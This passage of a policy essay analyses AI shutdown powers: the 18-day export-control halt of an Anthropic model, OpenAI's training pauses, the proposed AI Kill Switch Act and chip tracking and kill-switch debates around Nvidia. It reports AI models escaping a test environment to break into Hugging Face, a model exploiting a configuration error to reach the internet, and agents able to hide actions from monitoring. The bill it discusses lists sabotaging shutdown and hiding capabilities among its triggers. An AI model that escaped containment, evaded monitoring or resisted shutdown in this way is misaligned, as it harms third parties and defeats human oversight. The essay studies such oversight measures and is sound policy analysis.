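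The classifier was a safety repair, since it dealt with the fault that had prompted the order. But Anthropic says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested both the old and new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the need for repair does not explain why the models had to stay off for 18 days.

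The promises about future models covered much more than the fault, and the government's bargaining power probably helped it get them. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion, and Bove notes that open hostility with the administration could obstruct the sale. As in the bargaining model, each week of the halt gave Anthropic more reason to concede. The government also had reasons to settle. Rozenshtein thought a long ban could shake confidence in the American AI industry, and Sacks wrote that the administration wanted Fable 5 back in general release "as soon as possible", according to InfoQ (2026).

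Anthropic gave up little in some of the concessions. It had worked with the government on testing models before release for nearly two years, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued days before the letter that the government should be able to block models that posed unacceptable risks. The outcome therefore seems to combine repair and bargaining, but it is hard to tell how much each contributed because the talks were private. Fortune (2026) reported that even when Mythos 5 partly returned, it was unclear what Anthropic had done to satisfy the government.

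The halt ended much sooner than Japan's reactor shutdown, partly because one department could lift it and both sides wanted it to end. The dispute could return. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, warns in its title against treating the settlement as permanent. Fable 5 again runs without a licence, but Anthropic now has a strong reason to consult the government before launching anything similar.

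### Was using the model an export?

The Commerce Department acted through an "is informed" letter, which tells a company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The requirement applies immediately, without public consultation. The department had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Rozenshtein considers the legal authority plausible for Fable 5, but says its reach depends on what the government treats as the export.

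A model's weights fit the law best, since they are the technology itself. But the weights stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the model, so controlling them would affect few people besides the company's foreign employees. Rozenshtein points out that such a control could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the safeguards.

The government could instead treat certain answers as exports. The export rules define "technology" to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. That would justify blocking dangerous answers, but most requests to a model have nothing to do with cyberattacks.

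The theory that all use of the model is an export is the most doubtful. Export controls have not traditionally applied to foreigners who use American software over the internet. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover it. Rozenshtein argues that the department could defend a complete ban only by showing that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to block the dangerous answers.

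Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more sceptical. It notes that the letter relied on a rule about military intelligence users from specified countries but covered foreigners from every country. The essay also argues that letting someone use a model does not "release" its technology, because the user sees only the answers. The department might reply that rivals can copy some of the model's abilities by training their own models on those answers. The essay compares this with software that a company supplies in machine-readable form. Experts can sometimes reconstruct the original code from such software, but the rules do not treat giving it to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

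The essay has the better argument on this point. If being possible to copy were enough to make something an export, the exception for machine-readable software would make little sense. The essay also responds to the theory about dangerous outputs, noting that the letter restricted the models themselves and did not mention particular answers.

In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), members of Congress asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process for controlling an emerging technology. According to S&P Global, Jeffrey Kessler, who is in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one.

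A start-up called Legion LegalTech challenged the order in court (Anderson, Frazier and colleagues, 2026, *Rational Security*). The Commerce Department withdrew the controls about a week later, so the order no longer applied.

### An order that ends by itself

The Atlantic Council article proposes that Congress limit such emergency orders. Before suspending public access to a model, the government would have to make a written finding of broad, ongoing harm and send it to the relevant congressional committees within 48 hours. The order would expire after 30 days unless the government renewed it with new evidence.

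An expiring order would reverse the default again. Fable 5 originally ran unless someone stopped it, and under Lutnick's letter it stayed off unless the Commerce Department acted. Under an expiring order, it would come back after 30 days unless the government renewed the order.

A 30-day limit would have strengthened Anthropic's position in the talks, although it would not have brought Fable 5 back sooner, because the department withdrew its order after 18 days. By the eighteenth day, the company would have known that it had at most 12 more days to wait unless the government found new evidence, and it could have rejected any demand that would harm it more than waiting those 12 days. The Atlantic Council similarly says that an expiry date would have stopped the order from becoming an "open-ended bargaining chip".

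The weakness of requiring new evidence is that an operator could wait for the order to expire instead of repairing a real fault. If nobody learned anything new, the government might be unable to renew the order even though the model was as dangerous as when the order was issued. Requiring new evidence would help prevent the kind of routine renewals that have kept American national emergencies in force for decades, but requiring proof that the danger still exists might also prevent them, without releasing an unrepaired model.

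A finding of "ongoing harm" would also come too late for some dangers. If a model could help someone attack a power grid, officials would want to act before the attack. The Atlantic Council says the Fable 5 restriction might still have happened under its rules, but nobody has publicly pointed to any harm the model had caused.

The article would also divide the authority. CAISI would assess models, and the Commerce Department's export control bureau could restrict one only after a written finding from CAISI. A stop order would therefore need 2 of 2 bodies to act, and either could prevent it by doing nothing. This would make hasty orders less likely, but CAISI is underfunded and has no confirmed director, so it might respond slowly and leave a dangerous model running.

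### OpenAI pauses its own training

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, cites this incident and early evidence that an unreleased model called Astra might have reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's risk framework. OpenAI had paused some of its training for two weeks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that this was the first time the company had paused parts of its AI development because of safety concerns.

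The second pause began in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and restarted training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

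OpenAI was both the operator and the holder in these pauses. It could act without a legal dispute, and no outside party could demand concessions before training restarted. The work that resumed on 1 October was training and the company's internal use of its leading models, so the direct burden fell mainly on OpenAI.

But OpenAI also decided alone when it was safe to continue, and every extra day of the pause delayed its own products. It announced the October restart only on 23 October. The safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research had separately found weaknesses in its internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*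 (2026).

Both pauses were short, so they are weak evidence that a company would stop for a year if a problem took that long to fix. A long pause would let competitors overtake the company. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters it was important to build tools that help companies and countries coordinate such pacing.

OpenAI has also introduced a small permission to continue for its own staff. When its monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, safety, security and research teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. The monitoring adds an estimated 20 percent to the inference compute it covers.

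A rule like this can tolerate many more unwanted stops than the soft pause could. If the monitoring raised 100 such alerts a week and staff cleared 95 in time, OpenAI would have to pause five activities but could continue the rest of its work. But the teams work for a company that wants its training to finish, so the rule depends on whether they feel free to stop an expensive run.

### A shutdown power for Homeland Security

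Two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House. The bill covers AI systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop. It applies to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the companies themselves would carry out any order to slow or shut down a model. The government would not have its own switch. The companies would also have to preserve the model's weights, so a shutdown would not destroy the model.

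The text of U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) lets the Secretary of Homeland Security issue an order only after determining that one of these incidents has occurred:

- the AI system sabotages an instruction to shut it down;
- it does something its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage;
- it hides its abilities, intentions or actions from monitoring;
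- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The Secretary must consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, but neither can veto the order. The response has to be proportionate to the incident.

This power would probably not have covered Fable 5. Amazon's researchers deliberately bypassed the model's safeguards, and nobody claimed that it had escaped control or caused deaths or large losses. The bill would also leave the Commerce Department's export powers in place, so the department could still send a letter like Lutnick's.

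It is also unclear whether the bill would cover the Hugging Face breach, because the bill excludes incidents during structured testing. The breach began in an internal test, and one of the models involved was unreleased. But the bill defines red-teaming, one form of structured testing, as taking place in a controlled environment. Lawyers could argue that the test was no longer controlled once the models reached another company's systems.

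An order under the bill would have no end date. The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime. If the Secretary did not decide within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court.

| Halt | Who can end it | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Lutnick's letter of June 2026 | Commerce Department or a court | The restriction continues |
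| OpenAI's training pauses | OpenAI | Training stays off |
| Order under the AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security or a court | The restriction continues |
| Order under the Atlantic Council proposal | The government or a court | The model returns after 30 days |

A company that defied an order could be fined up to $20 million a day. That is nearly 15 times the daily revenue of a company earning the minimum $500 million a year from its system, but about 15 percent of the daily revenue of one earning $50 billion. For the larger company, paying the fine could cost less than switching the system off. The government could also ask a court to enforce the order.

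In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said the power was "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways" than to stop an emergency. He also feared that companies would meet the government's minimum standard and then stop competing on safety. The Fable 5 case partly supports his first concern, since officials used a broad power against one company on disputed evidence. But the bill would cover a narrower set of incidents than the authority Lutnick claimed, and it would require a report to Congress after each order.

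The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their fourth-highest post, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended on 3 January. If Congress does not, the bill's supporters will have to introduce it again.

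## Nvidia chips and buyers' fear of an off-switch

The letter that shut down Claude Fable 5 applied to a model on a company's own servers. Governments and businesses worldwide also run AI on American chips they own, and they have to consider whether the US government could stop those too. Nobody has shown that Nvidia's AI chips contain an off-switch. But buyers will depend for years on the chips they choose today, so the possibility of a shutdown can affect purchases long before anyone is able to shut the chips down.

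Nvidia is the obvious company to worry about. In *This Chip will Self-Destruct*, Kellerman puts Nvidia's share of the world market for AI chip design at between 70 and 95 percent.

### The H20 dispute

Nvidia developed the H20 for Chinese customers after the United States restricted sales of more powerful chips in 2023. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned the company to explain "backdoor" risks in the chip. A backdoor is a hidden way into a system that bypasses its owner's controls.

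The regulator gave two reasons. The first was that American lawmakers wanted exported chips to have location tracking. Export Compliance Daily's *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible Security Risks of Exported H20 Chips* (2025) took this as a reference to a bill called the Chip Security Act. The second was that American AI experts had "revealed" that Nvidia's technologies for tracking and "remote shutdown" were already mature, as translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*.

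The claim about tracking was plausible. Kellerman describes how a start-up located an Nvidia H100 to within 500 kilometres by programming it to exchange signals with Google data centres and using the response times. The claim about shutdown was much weaker, because Ansari's 2026 review still rated off-switches built into hardware as needing research and development.

Nvidia replied the same day that its chips had no backdoors for remote access or control, DW reported. It then argued at greater length, in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, that its chips do not have kill switches and should not have them. The same family of chips runs medical scanners and air-traffic radar, so an attacker who learned to use a built-in switch could do damage far outside AI. Nvidia compared building in a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake.

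Its historical example was the Clipper Chip, a 1993 American encryption device that gave the government a way to read users' messages. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and its existence made people trust the technology less. An off-switch would stop machines rather than read messages, but both kinds of access give attackers a valuable target.

Nvidia had a commercial reason to reassure its customers. Its objection is strongest against a secret switch that works "without user knowledge and consent". An offline licence that the seller disclosed would not be secret, but it would still depend on a signing key that an attacker could steal or destroy, so the argument about a single point of failure also applies to it.

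### Why Chinese purchases fell

Export rules had hurt sales before the regulator acted. In April 2025 the Commerce Department began requiring a licence for the H20, and Nvidia expected a charge of up to $5.5 billion, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China* (2025). The summons came three months later, so it can't have caused that charge.

In July the United States reversed the April decision. DW cites a Reuters report that Nvidia had ordered 300,000 H20 chips from its manufacturer, TSMC, which suggests Nvidia expected many Chinese customers. But according to *China Reconsiders U.S. AI Processors*, Nvidia and its rival AMD got a cool welcome and had to reassure the Chinese government that their products were safe. American rules allowed the sales by then, so something else was holding them back.

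Security concerns could explain the summons, and so could industrial policy. China wants its own chip industry, and a warning about American chips sends business to domestic suppliers such as Huawei. Either motive would lead a regulator to take the same steps, so the summons alone doesn't show which mattered more.

Smuggling provides some evidence of private buyers' demand for American chips. Kellerman cites an estimate that about 140,000 advanced AI chips entered China illegally in 2024. In November 2026 the server maker Gigabyte said that machines with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, reportedly found in Shanghai, were ones it had shipped to Malaysia late in 2025, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance*. Some buyers were apparently still willing to get American chips illegally after the summons, even though the alleged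 risk of a remote shutdown would apply to smuggled chips as well.

The fear therefore seems to have reduced purchases mainly through the Chinese state. I doubt it would have reduced them much without China's wish to replace American suppliers, but nobody has published a measurement that separates the two effects.

Later sales figures don't settle the question, because export rules kept changing. In January 2026 the United States let Nvidia sell a stronger chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers, Newsday reported. By August, Nvidia's revenue from chips for Chinese data centres was near zero, according to a company statement cited by The Standard. Nvidia later stopped selling the H200 in China. It still earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips there in the three months to October, according to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*.

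The repeated changes may themselves have discouraged customers. Fear of a ban on next year's chips gives a company much the same reason to find another supplier as fear of an off-switch in this year's chips.

### The Chip Security Act

The bill that prompted the Chinese complaint was meant to catch smugglers. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, led the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), dated 8 May. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) followed a week later with sponsors from both parties, including Bill Foster, a Democrat from Illinois, and Ted Lieu, who later introduced the AI Kill Switch Act.

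The House bill would have required exported AI chips to verify their location within 180 days of becoming law. It also told the Commerce Department to study "methods to modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law read the same clause in the Senate bill as the beginning of a kill switch, although the clause asked only for a study. But the House bill also said that if the Commerce Secretary found one of the methods appropriate, the department had to require it. The bill could therefore have led from tracking chips to disabling them, which gave Chinese officials some reason to be suspicious.

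The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The House Foreign Affairs Committee nevertheless approved a revised version 42 to 0 on 26 March, according to WTFVote's *Chip Security Act*. Supporters had removed much of what alarmed the critics. FDD Action (2026), which backs the bill, pointed to a new rule that the required mechanisms would not affect how chips work.

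By June, sponsors were offering it as an amendment to the annual defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

| | House bill, May 2025 | Amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First deadline | 180 days | One year |
| How to check on chips | Location verification | Several options, including site audits, company attestations and location signals |
| Study of ways to alter illegally acquired chips | Required | No longer listed |
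| Stronger mechanisms later | Commerce must require those it finds appropriate | Commerce may require them |
| Kill switches | Not mentioned | The Act doesn't direct Commerce to require them |

The provision in the last row gives foreign buyers less assurance than a ban on kill switches would. It prevents anyone from reading the Act as an order to install them, but another clause leaves the department's existing powers unchanged.

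Some people thought the revisions had weakened the bill too much. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, complained that stronger mechanisms might not become compulsory until four years after the bill passed, and warned that a company could move incriminating chips before a scheduled inspection.

In November Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia representatives had reacted to the tracking proposals in technical talks with "yeah, of course we can do this", which undercut the industry's main objection. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked for confirmation. Foster supports the bill, so his word alone is limited evidence. But Nvidia had already announced, in December 2025, a tool that could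 report chips' locations, which makes his account easier to believe.

Foster, a sponsor of the tracking bill, also said he would introduce a stricter bill in the new year that would require licences to operate advanced chips. Buyers who suspect that tracking is a first step towards control can cite his plan as evidence.

On 3 December 2026, Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to include the Chip Security Act in the final defence bill, according to unnamed sources quoted by Eastland. The act was not yet law, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

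### What Nvidia's tracking tool can do

Nvidia changed its policy that same week. On 30 November it said it would require "non-US Neocloud providers", specialist companies that rent out AI computing, to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Customers would use the tool to verify their chips' identity and location for American export audits, according to the statement quoted in Mint's *Nvidia announces expanded national security, export control compliance programs*. At the time, Congress was about to question Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips reaching China, and American officials were investigating Megaspeed, a large customer in Singapore that denies wrongdoing.

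Tracking a chip's location does not give anyone the power to disable it. Jacobs reports in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence can't switch off a chip or change how it behaves. If a chip sold to a company in Malaysia turned up in Shanghai, the Commerce Department could investigate the seller and Nvidia could refuse the company's next order, but the chip would keep working.

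A server can check a chip's location by timing its reply. Light in an optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres away, since the signal has to travel there and back. Someone trying to cheat can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but can't make it seem closer unless something else replies in its place.

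Fleet Intelligence relies on the customer's cooperation. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that customers install an open-source program on their servers, and the program reads data from the chips and sends it to a cloud service run by Nvidia. TechCrunch, quoted in Korea JoongAng Daily, reported that the tool doesn't give the data directly to Nvidia and can't identify smuggled chips by itself. Both descriptions could be right if Nvidia stores the data but customers control who sees it.

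A smuggler can leave the program out, but the requirement could still help auditors find gaps. If a provider bought 10,000 chips and could account for only 9,000, auditors would know to ask about the rest. Nvidia says the program covers more than 100,000 chips. That is about 0.5 percent of the roughly 20 million advanced AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten estimate exist. Nvidia has not said when the requirement will begin.

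The new policy is consistent with Nvidia's promise not to build kill switches, but less consistent with the same 2025 statement's defense of "optional software features, controlled by the user", because the software is no longer optional for these providers. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* describes an earlier step, in which cloud companies in the region reportedly had to join the system to become official partners and get preferred access to chips. Nvidia was already using its control over future supply to get customers to join, without any switch in the chips they had.

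### When the United States holds the switch

In *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject “Kill Switches” For AI*, Castro argued against proposals to require periodic licences for exported chips. In one of his examples, an Indian company sells its chips to a Chinese firm or provides computing to the Chinese military, and the issuer refuses to renew the chips' licences. The proposals were designed for cases like this, but the issuer could also refuse renewal to an Indian company that had broken no rule. Castro thought even close allies would resent that, and that American suppliers would lose business to foreign ones. He pointed out that American officials had objected to Chinese-made port cranes and connected cars because China might disable them remotely.

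How much risk a buyer will accept depends on the alternatives and on the damage from a halt. Suppose a cloud company would earn $100 million a year with Nvidia chips and $85 million with slower domestic ones. If a halt would wipe out a year's earnings, Nvidia is still the better choice as long as the chance of a halt is below 15 percent a year. If a halt would also cost $200 million in penalties and lost customers, the limit falls to 5 percent (15 ÷ 300). A government that expected another $2.7 billion of damage to its armed forces and public services would accept a risk of only 0.5 percent (15 ÷ 3,000). This is one reason a government may reject chips that its own companies are eager to buy.

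Many buyers have no alternative to Nvidia, at least for now. Kellerman compares the problem to the American F-35 fighter, which has no kill switch but which allied air forces can't keep flying without American updates, parts and data. Europe is trying to reduce its dependence in chips with a €43 billion programme meant to raise its share of world production from 10 to 20 percent by 2030. Kellerman cites an estimate that the share will reach only 11.7 percent. A threatened halt might therefore lose Nvidia few European sales this decade while giving Europe another reason to fund its own chip industry.

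The June amendment addresses this possibility by requiring the Commerce Department to compare foreign chips with American ones every year. The department could waive the security requirements if they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness and if other export powers could not deal with an ample supply of foreign chips outside the rules.

Losing customers to chips without locks would also weaken a pause. If fear of a halt raised the share of the world's AI compute without locks from 10 to 30 percent, three times as much would keep running when the locked chips stopped. The buyers most likely to leave are those who expect someone to use the lock against them, so a pause might stop cooperative countries and miss the ones that most worried its designers.

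### Sharing the switch

One reply is that buyers fear the United States rather than pauses themselves. If several bodies held the authority to grant permission and a refusal stopped everyone's chips equally, no government could use a refusal to punish a rival. *Superintelligence Strategy* expects even bitter adversaries to share an interest in preventing catastrophes. Kellerman admires this hope but thinks tracking and remote disabling would more likely give the United States power to coerce others.

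Treating exported and domestic chips equally addresses part of buyers' fear of an off-switch. The current American proposals don't do this, since the June amendment applies to exported chips and exempts those in the United States.

However, a rule like Buterin's, which requires all three holders to sign, gives each holder a veto. Suppose a buyer thinks that the United States, as sole holder, has a 2 percent chance of stopping its chips in any year. With three independent holders, each with the same 2 percent chance of refusing, the risk rises to 5.9 percent. Holders should refuse less often when a halt also stops their own chips, but each one's chance of refusing would have to fall by about two-thirds, to 0.67 percent, to bring the buyer's risk back to 2 percent.

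Giving the buyer's government one of the three keys would not protect it either. If China held one, it could stop American chips but could not keep its own chips running after another key holder refused permission. It could threaten to refuse too, but the threat would have no effect while all the chips were already off.

A 2 of 3 rule would better protect China from a refusal by one other holder, but it would also let the other two overrule a warning from China. A scheme that reassures buyers therefore makes it harder to act on one holder's warning.

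Shared keys also don't protect buyers against a second, hidden switch like the one the Chinese regulator alleged in 2025. To rule that out, buyers would need to inspect the chip's design and manufacture, and Nvidia might be unwilling to show its most valuable secrets to a customer trying to build a competing product.

### What a weapon owner gains from a lock

The United States kept the codes to the locks on its own nuclear weapons, so no other government could withhold them. It bore the burden of the locks and also got their protection against misuse.

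A company that buys a chip with a lock controlled by others bears the losses if the chip stops, but the others decide when that happens. The company might benefit if a pause prevented a catastrophe, but so would everyone who had bought chips without locks. One buyer's lock makes almost no difference to the world's safety, so each buyer would prefer that others accepted the locks. Buyers would find a lock more attractive if they held the key themselves, because it could make stolen chips worthless to the thief.

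The closest nuclear parallel to the chip buyer is an ally whose aircraft carried locked American bombs. The ally accepted a lock it didn't control because the bombs belonged to the United States, which would not have provided them on other terms. A chip seller can make a similar offer. Both versions of the Chip Security Act suggest that export rules could be looser for chips with security mechanisms, so a country that now gets few advanced chips might accept tracking to get more. Accepting a lock that can stop the chips is a bigger concession than accepting tracking, and a buyer that can buy from Huawei instead has less reason to make it.
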